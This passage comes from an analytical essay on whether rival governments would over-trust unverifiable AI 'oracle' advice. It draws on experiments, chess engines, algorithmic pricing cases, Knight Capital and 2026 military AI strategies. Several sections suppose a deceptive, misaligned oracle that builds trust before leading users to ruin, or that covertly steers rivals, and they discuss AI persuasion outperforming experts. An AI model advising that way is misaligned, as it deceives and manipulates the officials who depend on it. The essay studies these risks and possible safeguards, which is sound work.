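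A government will find it harder to stay cautious if it believes that its rival follows an oracle more fully than it does. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) tested a related belief among roughly 3,000 Italian firms in a Bank of Italy survey. They asked each firm what share of its competitors used AI or robots. They then gave a random half of the firms the true figures for businesses of the same size in the same sector, and asked every firm about its plans for 2027.

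*Competing in the Dark*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study, reports that the firms underestimated their competitors' adoption by 24.6 percentage points on average. Firms that learned the true rate raised their expectations of competitors' future adoption, and many also raised their own plans for robots. For each percentage point increase in the share of competitors that a firm expected to adopt advanced technology, its own intended adoption of robots rose by 0.735 points.

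Cullen and colleagues found no significant effect on plans to use AI, though they could not rule out a modest one. About half the firms already planned to use AI by 2027, which left less room for an increase. Robots are also a mature technology whose value a manufacturer can judge, whereas a competitor that buys an AI system may only be trying it out. An oracle's advice would be even harder to judge from outside, so news that a rival had started using an oracle might have little effect until the rival visibly did better.

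Firms that changed their plans after hearing of rivals buying robots may have worried about losing customers, which is competitive pressure, or may have concluded that robots work well. The data cannot fully separate these motives, according to the Institute's summary. UCLA Anderson Review also notes that the researchers did not check whether firms carried out their plans.

One result conflicts with the previous section's theory that concealment makes restraint harder. These firms felt less pressure because they did not know how far their rivals had gone. If governments also underestimate how much their rivals rely on machines, secrecy may keep the pressure down for a time. But governments that tend to assume the worst about an enemy would overestimate that reliance, and a survey of firms cannot show which mistake is more common among governments.

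### Advisers of hidden quality

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people with no rival discount doubtful advice correctly. Volunteers read transcripts from a 1950s American television game show. In each transcript, three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. The volunteers guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and chose whether to keep their own answer or switch. A correct final answer could earn them $3.

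The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, but Bhattacharya and colleagues selected them so that the adviser was right on one, two or three transcripts out of five. They told only half the volunteers how often the adviser was right.

| Adviser's accuracy | Switched to its answer: accuracy hidden | Switched: accuracy disclosed | Change in volunteers' accuracy: hidden | Change: disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
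| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

Volunteers who did not know the adviser's quality relied on all three about equally. They expected it to be right about 60 per cent of the time whatever its actual accuracy, so the best adviser met their expectations and the worst one misled them. This miscalibration occurred even though the volunteers had no rivals.

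Disclosure helped less than the table suggests. With the worst adviser, the group that was not told the adviser's accuracy finished at 26 per cent correct, and the group that was told finished at 25 per cent. The uninformed group had started about six points higher and lost that lead by switching. The clearest benefit came with the middling adviser, where the informed group finished at 44 per cent and the uninformed group at 38.

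Volunteers sometimes followed an adviser even when they knew it was right only 20 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the three contestants. They adopted its answer in 14 per cent of cases, mostly when they had little confidence in their own or found the transcript hard. This is a discouraging sign for the use of oracles, since officials would have little confidence in their own view of a plan they could not understand.

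Disclosing a success rate is also impossible for the advice that matters most. Bhattacharya and colleagues could disclose one because they already knew the right answer for each transcript, but nobody can calculate a success rate for an oracle's advice on wars that have not happened. Officials would have to rely on their own expectations of that rate, and a system with an impressive record on easier questions would probably raise those well above 60 per cent.

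Bhattacharya and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which most people declined to consult a lie-detection algorithm, even when it was free or nearly free. The minority who did consult it almost always followed its answer. If officials behaved the same way, few would weigh the oracle's answer after asking for it, so the decision that mattered would be whether to ask.

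### Advice to people who are competing

*Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published experiment to the problem of rival oracles, in which people in direct competition received algorithmic advice. In the paper's first experiment, 107 volunteers set prices between 10 and 100 over ten rounds, in groups of three that changed each round. The volunteer who set the lowest price in a group earned that amount, and the other two earned nothing. Some volunteers received suggested prices averaging 55, which were much too high for anyone who wanted to win.

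Volunteers who received personal suggestions initially set prices about 7 points higher than people without advice, though the difference was only weakly significant. The gap between their prices and the algorithm's suggestions then grew by about 2.5 points every round, because anyone who followed the suggestion lost to someone who set a lower price.

Competition here made people abandon a machine's advice, the opposite of what the race models predict for oracles. The difference comes from the quick feedback, since players who followed the advice lost money within a minute and had nine more rounds to apply what they had learned. Competition pushes people towards whatever they can see succeeding, so if a misaligned oracle's advice brought success for years before it brought ruin, competition would lead its users to trust it.

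The suggestions kept some influence even after people had stopped following them. Volunteers with personal suggestions treated them as an upper limit, setting a higher price in only 3.6 per cent of cases, compared with the 10.8 per cent expected if prices and suggestions had been unrelated. A state that discounts its oracle's recommendations might likewise still let them limit the options it considers.

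In the second experiment, 129 volunteers played in fixed groups of three, each choosing how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. The market price was 100 minus the group's total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. If all three players maximize their own profit, they end up producing 24.75 units each, but they all earn more if each produces only 16.5. One version of the algorithm calculated each player's most profitable response to the rivals' last choices. Another subtracted 8.25 units from that amount, and nobody was told about the subtraction.

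In the last round, volunteers with the biased advice produced about 21 units each, compared with about 25 for those with the unbiased personal advice and about 28 for those with no advice, according to trend lines fitted by Rebholz and colleagues. The group with biased advice also earned the most. Its members had moved partway toward acting as a cartel without communicating or knowing that the algorithm was steering them that way.

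They profited from this at the expense of imaginary customers. The result still matters for safety because it shows that a hidden bias can survive 25 rounds of competition if it leaves every follower better off. An oracle could use the same method to get both rivals to disarm a particular defence if its own goals required it. More hopefully, the method could also serve an oracle whose goal was peace, but neither government could tell which kind of oracle it had.

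### Automation bias and persuasion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust it. Reviewing earlier research, Rebholz and colleagues report that people often turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but tend to prefer its advice to a human's when they know nothing about its performance. This combination is a problem with oracles, because officials won't be put off by mistakes they cannot recognise.

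Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, final version 2024) studied human and AI-based decision making in national security across nine countries. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared automation bias and algorithm aversion at the United States Military Academy with those in the general public. Future officers are a better stand-in than online volunteers for the people who would handle an oracle's advice in a crisis. Comparisons between countries or professions can show who defers most to a machine, but showing how a rival changes that deference requires some participants to face one and others not to.

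A superhuman adviser would also argue for its recommendations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations between persuaders and 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than all of these experts, even when the experts chose their own topics, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

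The AI systems' advantage came mainly from producing more information faster. Once Hackenburg and colleagues made them write at human speed and length, coached experts could match them. Similarly, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the number of facts in a message mattered more than the size of the model or how well it tailored the message to the reader, although studies of tailoring have had conflicting results.

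A ministry could therefore limit its oracle to short answers and allow a day between them, a simple safeguard that would remove much of the persuasive advantage measured so far. But the ministry would get less information and get it more slowly, which adds to the discounting tax, and a rival that doesn't limit its own oracle avoids this added disadvantage. The safeguard might also fail against a system that could persuade in a few sentences, since the AI in the experiments was more persuasive because of the quantity of its output.

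Persuasion makes it harder for a government to discount advice deliberately. If the oracle can persuade officials that it is more likely to be aligned, the estimate they use to discount its reports is no longer independent of the oracle. It would help to have one group of officials set the discount and another read the arguments, provided that the first group never spoke to the oracle.

### The missing experiment

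No known published experiment varies whether people face a rival and measures how much they then rely on advice. Domingos and Han studied rivals but included no advisers, Bhattacharya and colleagues studied advisers without any competition, and every participant in the study by Rebholz and colleagues had competitors. These designs therefore can't measure overtrust caused by competition.

A suitable test would be cheap to run. Players could compete in the two-state game described earlier, in the version where a player who follows honest advice always beats one who checks. They would receive £10 for winning, £5 for losing and nothing after a disaster, and would know the chance that their adviser was dishonest. Other players would face the same adviser without a rival and receive £10 whenever they avoided a disaster.

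| Chance that the adviser is dishonest | Best choice alone | Best choice against a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Check | Follow |
| 40% | Check | Check |

If people with a rival followed the advice more often at 10 per cent, the experiment would have found the kind of overtrust the models predict. If they also followed it more often at 40 per cent, rivalry would be making them more reckless than the payoffs justify. Domingos and Han's players paid little attention to the level of risk, which gives some reason to expect this second result.

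The experimenter would have to tell participants the odds, because a rival might also change what they believe about the adviser, and that would be miscalibration. Asking participants for their beliefs instead can affect their choices. When Bhattacharya and colleagues asked some volunteers how accurate they thought the AI was before letting them switch, the question changed how often they took the worst adviser's answer.

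Even a successful test would leave important questions open. In Domingos and Han's experiment, each participant's total bonus was at most £5, and nobody knows whether people become more careful or more desperate when a city is at stake. The setback in that experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. If it harmed both sides, people might take fewer risks out of concern for others or themselves, or more because a rival's recklessness had already put them in danger.

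Advice that nobody can check is the hardest feature to reproduce in the laboratory. Players know the odds or can learn them, because the experimenter has to know the right answer to pay them. A partial solution is to give players problems that the experimenter can solve but they cannot, such as advanced chess positions for beginners, and to hide the adviser's record. Players would then have to decide how far to trust a more capable adviser while a rival faced the same decision, but the experimenter could still tell them afterwards who had been right.

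## Chess, rental pricing and trading: fields where rivals already use machine advice

Chess players, landlords, petrol stations and stockbrokers have for years competed with the help of machines whose reasoning they cannot fully follow. Their experience shows what users lose by overriding a machine, whether their rivals end up following it too, and what can lead users to check the advice again. None of these machines advises on national strategy, and nothing suggests that anyone built them to deceive their users.

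### Chess with engines

A chess engine is a program that scores positions and recommends moves. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, introduced "advanced chess", in which both players could consult an engine during the game but still chose their own moves. From 2005 organisers held large "freestyle" tournaments, which also admitted teams and any mixture of people and programs. A human playing with an engine became known as a centaur.

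Centaurs, teams of humans and chess engines, were at first stronger than engines alone. After a 2005 tournament in which they beat the best machines, Kasparov called the combination of human strategy and computer calculation overwhelming. But according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the human usually only decided which program to follow when several disagreed, and by 2024 a program was making that choice too.

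Even in the best years of freestyle chess, the human contribution was hard to measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate 850 performances by freestyle entrants and 849 by engines alone, all from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the 2013 engine's preferred move, but their average error was slightly larger than that of the engines alone.

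In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) followed 112 chess players through ordinary tournaments, centaur tournaments, where players could consult a chess program, and engine tournaments, where the program played alone and the human only selected and tuned it.

| | Ordinary | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games ending in a draw | 39% | 54% | 77% |
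| Average length (moves by each side) | 40 | 50 | 70 |

In ordinary chess, a player whose rating was 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, the same difference had almost no effect, and the engine's rating had almost none either. But a player whose record in earlier centaur games was one standard deviation better was nearly 8 percentage points more likely to win, and the skill behind that record had no clear relation to ordinary chess skill. Krakowski and colleagues suggest that these players were good at choosing engines, adjusting them and exploiting the weaknesses of an opponent's engine.

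The study does not separate out the moves on which a human overruled the engine, so it cannot show whether those moves helped. It also ends in 2017, just before engines that evaluate positions with neural networks overtook older engines.

Correspondence chess provides more recent evidence. Players send each other moves over months or years, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) generally lets them use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who had just won the 32nd world championship, describes how he used to beat opponents who also had engines. In one game, the engines of the time favoured a move that won a pawn but led to a drawn ending. Edwards played a different move, having worked out that it led to a winning ending too far ahead for the engines to calculate. For another game, he prepared a new idea in advance and confirmed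 it with a computer.

Edwards tried something similar in the world final. He had found a slow plan to force an enemy pawn forward, after which his pieces would break through. It took him 37 moves to get the pawn part of the way. He believed he could force it further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw under the rules of chess. He chose another plan and drew anyway. He won the title with two wins, one of which came from a clerical error.

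Earlier champions' margins show how much has changed. The figures come from Edwards, the standings of the *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament*, and the official ICCF *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025).

| World final | Champion's wins minus losses |
|---|---|
| 5th | 12 |
| 27th | 3 |
| 32nd | 2 |
| 33rd | 0, apart from wins caused by an opponent's death |

The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws in 136 games. All ten wins followed the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, the winner of the 27th final, and the ten players with those wins shared the title. By August 2026, 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final had finished, all as draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* for 2026.

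Draws are also common outside these finals. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, says about 95 per cent of games between top-rated correspondence players end in draws. He examined almost 150,000 games between closely matched opponents and found that draws became more common as the players' ratings rose. He names powerful engines as a primary cause. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, says the share of draws is around 98 per cent in many tournaments.

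### Why chess players stopped overriding

A player who follows a strong engine against another who does the same can expect a draw. Overriding the engine improves the player's expected score only if it wins more games than it loses. Some players still look for ways to do this. In the forum discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player recommends comparing several engines whose weaknesses the player knows, and searching opening books for mistakes that engines tend to miss. Wins have nearly disappeared at the top, which suggests that these methods now seldom produce a decisive advantage. The lack of wins doesn't prove that every override is harmless or useless, because a poor one may still end in a draw.

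Rival chess players have come to follow engines partly because the best ones are free. A player gains no lead over anyone else by using them but would lose heavily by giving them up. The same is true of the advice in Mattsson and colleagues' treasure game.

Engines also influence ordinary tournaments, where players can't consult them during a game but study with them beforehand. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) examines play after September 2020, when a much stronger version of the free engine Stockfish came out. Players had sometimes doubted earlier engines' evaluations, particularly in closed or strategic positions. In 36 of the 38 months starting in October 2020, the share of draws was higher than in any month from 2015 until the pandemic. The pandemic disrupted tournaments at almost the same time, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the new engine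 caused the increase.

Nothing has yet brought human checking back to top-level correspondence chess. According to the ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*, the rules committee discussed a separate division without engines, but the idea did not win majority support. Nickel describes a trial of a scoring system that gives a player more credit for drawing with extra material. This could separate players whose games all end in draws, but it gives them no reason to trust their engines less.

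Correspondence chess players can spend days or weeks on a single move, but they still defer to engines because their own judgement no longer adds much. Giving officials more time to review an oracle's plan could fail to help for the same reason.

Chess players probably do not overtrust their engines, however. An engine's recommendations deserve belief because it has proved itself in a huge number of games and is built to win, which is also the player's goal. Someone analysing a position at home, with no opponent, has the same reasons to believe it. Miller and colleagues proposed their experiment with hostile chess oracles because ordinary engines do not work against the player.

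### Landlords and RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to apartment landlords, who can accept a recommendation or set a different rent. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, alleging that it collected confidential data from competing landlords and used it to recommend rents to all of them.

In the amended complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register (2025), the government alleged that RealPage discouraged landlords from overriding its pricing recommendations. The company allegedly made recommendations easy to accept and slow to decline, and pressed landlords to turn on a setting that approved them automatically. The government also alleged that RealPage's own pricing advisers acted as a "check and balance" on property managers who departed from the recommendations, in order to increase acceptance.

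There are conflicting figures for how often landlords accepted the recommendations. Tenants who sued RealPage in a federal court in Tennessee alleged that landlords accepted 80 to 90 per cent of them, while the company has put the average for new leases below 50 per cent. The two sides may be counting differently. For example, a landlord who changes a recommended rent by ten dollars has followed the recommendation closely but could be counted as rejecting it. Recommendations can also influence rents that differ from them, as the suggested prices did in laboratory experiments by Rebholz and colleagues.

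Overriding therefore took property managers time and effort, but it is less clear that it cost landlords money. If every other landlord in a neighbourhood keeps rents high, one who charges a little less can fill empty flats sooner, so ordinary competition would push landlords to override some recommendations downward. According to the government, RealPage had to work against that pressure to keep acceptance high.

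The Justice Department quotes a landlord who liked RealPage's product because the algorithm used other subscribers' private data, and who called this "classic price fixing". It also quotes a RealPage executive who told a landlord that competitors' data could show when a $50 increase was possible instead of a $10 one.

These allegations never went to trial. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, and the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that the agreement is not an admission. The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) reports that the settlement carried no financial penalty. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). LivCor, one of the landlords in the case, separately agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states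 approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

Several terms of the settlement make RealPage's recommendations easier to override. Reed Smith, a law firm, explains in *Algorithmic pricing under pressure* that RealPage cannot require landlords to accept its recommendations, and automatic acceptance must work within limits the user chooses. Landlords must also be able to let recommendations fall below a set floor as easily as rise above a ceiling. The Justice Department lists further terms, including a court-appointed monitor and the removal or redesign of features that limited price cuts.

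These changes make it easier for a landlord to reject a recommendation, but they don't give him a reason to. If accepting a recommendation raises his profits, he has little reason to examine it, even if his tenants would have good reason to. The American Antitrust Institute's *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) reports that, according to the government, the company trained its pricing models on landlords' sensitive data. Restricting that data may matter more than making overrides easier, because it changes the recommendations themselves.

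### Petrol stations in Germany

The evidence from German petrol stations doesn't depend on allegations in a lawsuit. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) studied how it affected margins, the difference between what stations charged for fuel and what they paid for it.

The researchers had no list of stations that used the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in behaviour, such as a station changing its prices more often or responding to rivals much faster. To reduce the risk of confusing the software's effect with other changes at a station, they used adoption across its brand to predict whether that station would adopt the software.

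Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from adopting. Stations with competitors raised their margins by about 9 per cent on average. In markets with exactly two stations, the result depended on both:

| Stations using the software | Change in the market's average margin |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | 28% higher |

The pattern is consistent with the programs having stopped undercutting each other. If the software had simply been better than a manager at judging what drivers would pay, a station with no competitor should have gained too. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would give the programs time to learn that rivals respond quickly to a price cut. However, Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from prices, so they may have misclassified some stations, and they could not inspect the software to see what it had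 learned.

Both stations ended up better off, unlike the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, and drivers paid more. The average margin did not change when only one station adopted, so there is no sign that a station that held out fell behind a rival that adopted. A manager would adopt in the hope that the rival would too, not for fear of losing to it.

Both pricing cases therefore look more like weakened competition than the effect of competitive pressure, so they are poor evidence that rivalry forces people to follow machines they distrust. They do show that rivals can also follow machine advice without wanting to question it because it benefits all of them. Two governments could do the same if their oracles recommended policies that benefited both at the expense of a smaller country. Neither government would have much reason to check the advice, and the people harmed would have no access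 to it.

Outsiders had to intervene in the RealPage case because the users had no complaint. Regulators could intervene because they had power over every company involved and could demand internal documents. The small country in this example would rarely have such power over two stronger states.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In share trading, competition does eliminate human checks, because the first order to arrive often gets the best price. Trading programs send orders without asking anyone, so they are automation rather than advice, but they still show what happens when checking is too slow to compete. A trader who reviewed each order first would miss most of the trades the program is meant to make.

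On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, described the failure in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The New York Stock Exchange opened a new service for small investors' orders that morning, which the SEC had approved only about four weeks earlier. Knight had written new code so that its customers could use the service from the first day.

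A technician forgot to install the new code on one of Knight's eight servers. That server still contained an old trading function that Knight had not used since 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old function on. When customers' orders arrived, seven servers handled them properly and the eighth began running the old function.

The function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares to complete a customer's order. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part of the program that kept count and had not tested the old function afterwards, so the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

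Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error connected with the old function, but the company had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function as well. Staff had the authority to override the machine, but they did not understand it well enough to know which override would help.

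### A check that binds every rival

The SEC had already tried to deal with the wider problem of naked access, in which some brokers let clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. Aite Group, a research firm, estimated in 2009 that such orders made up 38 per cent of US share trading. A broker that introduced checks when its rivals did not would have slowed its clients down, and those who cared most about speed could have switched brokers.

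In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market-access rule, which made naked access illegal for everyone at once. Every broker with direct access to an exchange must run automatic checks on each order before it reaches the exchange, and block any that exceeds credit or capital limits or appears to be a mistake.

In the two-state game described earlier, the discounting tax came from a follower's better chance of beating a checker. If a rule makes both sides check and their checks take equally long, each again has an even chance of winning and the tax is zero. Checking may still leave both worse off, but neither loses the contest because of it. In practice, brokers with faster checking systems keep some advantage, so the tax shrinks but doesn't quite disappear. Competition then rewards brokers for checking faster instead of for not checking.

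The rule was in force at the time, but it did not save Knight. In its first case under the rule, the SEC found that Knight had broken it, and the company paid a $12 million penalty. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account in which the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading, and it relied on a person to watch the account. The positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. Because the rule also applied to Knight's rivals, it removed a competitive reason to skip the checks, but it could not ensure that a firm's checks worked.

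The checks in the market-access rule are also much simpler than a review of strategy. A program can tell almost instantly whether an order exceeds a limit, without judging whether the trade is wise. The nearest equivalent for an oracle would be a limit on the money or troops a government could commit to an unreviewed plan. Such a limit would work even if nobody understood the oracle's reasoning. But it would contain a bad plan only if the harm grew with the resources committed, and a single message to an enemy or leaked secret can do great harm while using hardly any resources.

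Brokers accept the rule because the SEC can inspect them, fine them and remove them from the market. Two rival states have no such regulator, so each would have to trust that the other had connected its limits to a mechanism that could stop an action, which Knight's managers had failed to confirm even at their own company.

### What fast feedback replaces

Users in these fields can learn whether a machine is good without learning how it reasons. Stockfish's 2020 version was about 130 rating points stronger than the one before, which gives it an expected score of about 68 per cent against the older version under the standard rating formula. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess could have the two play 100 games in hours, whereas a single correspondence game can take years. If the engines were equally strong, a given one would score 68 or more by luck in fewer than one in a thousand such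 matches, so one match would be enough to show which engine to follow.

Landlords can run the same test more slowly, by seeing within weeks whether their flats are letting at the recommended rent. Knight found out within an hour that its program was faulty. Outside investors rescued the firm a few days later, but other firms could study the failure and check their own systems.

Even quick feedback of this kind has gaps. Users learn only how the machine affects the results they measure, so a landlord could watch his income rise for years without seeing any harm to tenants. They also learn of a fault only after it has had some visible effect. Knight's old function stayed on its servers for nine years after the company stopped using it, and every ordinary day of trading in that time seemed to confirm that the system was safe.

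A government following an oracle's plan for a war or a ten-year rivalry would have almost none of this help. It cannot fight the war 100 times with each of two plans and count the victories. If it wins, it still won't know whether the rejected plan would have won with fewer losses. If the plan was a trap, the government may find out only when it is too late to act.

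## What armed forces and AI companies have done under competition

Armed forces and AI companies most closely resemble the rivals in the models. Armed forces prepare to fight opponents who are adopting the same technology, and the leading AI companies use the systems they sell in their own research. In 2026 both published a good deal about how they weigh speed against caution. Most of this material concerns building or adopting AI, so it is relevant to unverified advice only where someone then acts on a system's recommendations.

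### The memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War (a post formerly called Secretary of Defense), sent his senior commanders and officials a six-page memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He calls military AI a race for the foreseeable future, concludes that "speed wins", and tells them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

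Hegseth does not define alignment. If he means it in the AI researchers' sense, he is openly willing to use a doubtful adviser for the sake of speed. But the passage is about how quickly the department learns and adopts new tools, so he may have meant agreement among its many offices. His specific orders favour speed on either reading:

- The department must be able to field the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and this will be a primary criterion when it buys models.
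- A "Barrier Removal Board" will meet monthly, with authority to waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Hegseth lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where he wants obstacles removed.
- Officials must approach tradeoffs between risks as if the country were at war.
- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will face a review of their funding.

In the two-state game described earlier, "speed wins" means that a state that follows its oracle nearly always beats one that checks. Telling officials to act as if at war sets enmity high, whether or not there is a war. Under each assumption, a state in that game should accept a higher risk of dishonest advice. Hegseth gives no numbers, so it is unclear how unreliable a system would have to be before he preferred to wait.

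Hegseth also writes that the United States already leads its adversaries in integrating AI. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the side that is ahead has the least reason to race. Hegseth names no rival and gives no estimate of how far any rival relies on AI, though the strategy has a classified annex that may do so.

The 30-day rule makes it harder to learn whether an adviser is trustworthy. A six-month review might end after the vendor had replaced the model being tested. Each replacement also makes past use less informative, because good answers from last year's model are only weak evidence that this year's is honest. The rule does not forbid testing, and vendors test their models before release, but the department's own testers would have to finish within a month or catch up later.

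Hegseth did ask for one check on honesty when he ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. He wants models that answer truthfully and objects to what he calls ideological tuning. Such a benchmark could catch a model that slants its answers to questions with known answers, but it would be little help in checking a campaign plan, which has no known correct answer.

### From adopting tools to following advice

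The department had already launched GenAI.mil in December 2025. The platform offers commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian personnel. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Hegseth as saying that the department was building generative AI into its "daily battle rhythm". The Navy describes more ordinary uses. It is expanding training in these tools to save time and cut waste, according to *U.S. Navy*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics.

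Most of that work involves using AI without deferring to its judgment. An officer who asks a model to summarise a report can open the report and compare the summary with it. The figure of three million users is therefore evidence of enthusiasm for the tools, but it does not show whether anyone acts on advice they cannot judge.

A project called Agent Network comes closer to an oracle. Hegseth wants it to develop AI agents for "decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it). Staff can compare a recommendation to strike a particular vehicle with other intelligence, if they have time, but a recommended campaign may rest on guesses about how an enemy government will react over months, which they can debate but cannot verify.

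Elise Annett and James Giordano argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, written for the National Defense University, that the rapid introduction of commercial models into the department's networks is already shifting decision-making authority. This could happen without any order to defer to a machine. If an AI system selects the reports that reach a commander and drafts her three options, she still decides, but the system has largely determined what she can choose from. Annett and Giordano do not measure how often this happens.

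The services have turned the memorandum into their own plans. The Department of the Air Force (2026) cleared its AI strategy for publication in April and announced it together with a data strategy. In the announcement, *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*, officials promise an "AI-first force" with a "decision advantage" over rivals of similar strength. A decision advantage normally means deciding sooner and on better information than an opponent. Speed and better information can conflict when the information comes from a machine and takes time to check.

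The Navy published its strategy in the summer. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that Hung Cao, the Acting Secretary of the Navy, ordered an "AI War Council" to be created by the first quarter of the 2027 fiscal year (October to December 2026). The council's tasks include authorising in advance wartime changes to data sharing, secrecy rules and powers to deploy AI.

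Deciding this in peacetime lets officials consider, before they are under pressure, which safeguards they could safely relax. But it also means that relaxed rules are ready for use on the first day of a crisis. A rival who knows this has less reason to expect the Navy to be careful, and in a trust dilemma, that gives the rival less reason to be careful too.

Cao justified the strategy partly by citing recent fighting, in which US naval forces had shot down hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its allies. An interception succeeds or fails within minutes, so crews can learn quickly which software to trust. Chess players and share traders get similar feedback. But success at interception is a poor guide to how the same service should treat advice about the course of a war.

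Cao wants to double the number of qualified data engineers, data scientists and AI engineers by the last quarter of the 2029 fiscal year. This might help with checking, since more specialists could test more systems, but judging a campaign plan calls for different skills. The strategy's central process is designed for speed. It is a five-stage cycle for turning data into effects in combat, and it will also measure how quickly the Navy adapts to changing conditions, according to MeriTalk's *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI*.

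Hegseth also wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use AI systems and how much the systems contribute to missions. A usage figure rises whether staff accept a recommendation after a day of debate or after ten seconds. If the department also recorded how often staff rejected recommendations and how long they took to decide, it would have something like the acceptance rates at issue in the RealPage case. The public strategies include no such measure, and they don't show how commanders treat a machine's advice in private. They are also written for vendors, Congress and foreign governments, so their writers have a reason to sound bolder than daily practice.

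### Chinese military writing and the nuclear statement

Chinese strategists describe much the same race. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Elsa Kania reports that some Chinese military thinkers expected humans would eventually be unable to keep up with machine decisions in combat. If they are right, an army that checked each decision would be too slow to fight.

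Other Chinese defence experts worry about data, testing and whether AI systems are trustworthy enough for war, as Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University found when he reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The Communist Party also has reason to be cautious because it insists on controlling the army, and an officer who obeys a machine he does not understand may not be obeying the Party.

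China's army also has a reason besides foreign competition to rely on machines. Its newspapers have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. The calculations for a lone decision-maker showed that a user with poor judgement has less to lose by following a doubtful adviser, so an army that distrusts its own officers might defer to an oracle sooner.

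None of this writing has the authority of Hegseth's memorandum, which is an order. Journal authors disagree, and their articles do not show what Chinese commanders do. An American official who read only the articles about machine-speed war would probably overestimate how far China had gone, and a Chinese official who read only "speed wins" could make the same mistake about the United States. Either mistake can be enough to make that official's government hurry.

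The two countries have reached one agreement about AI in command. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not address advice from AI. A president who orders a launch because an oracle's recommendation was convincing has still kept control of the decision, in the plain sense of those words, even if nobody could check the oracle's reasoning.

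Biden and Xi may also have given up little by making the statement. Few disasters would be worse than a mistaken nuclear launch, so enmity is low in this case, and each country might have shown the same restraint anyway. The statement is therefore weak evidence that they could agree to be cautious about advice on trade, cyber-attacks or conventional war, where acting quickly brings a greater advantage.

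### A conditional pledge and a series of pauses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

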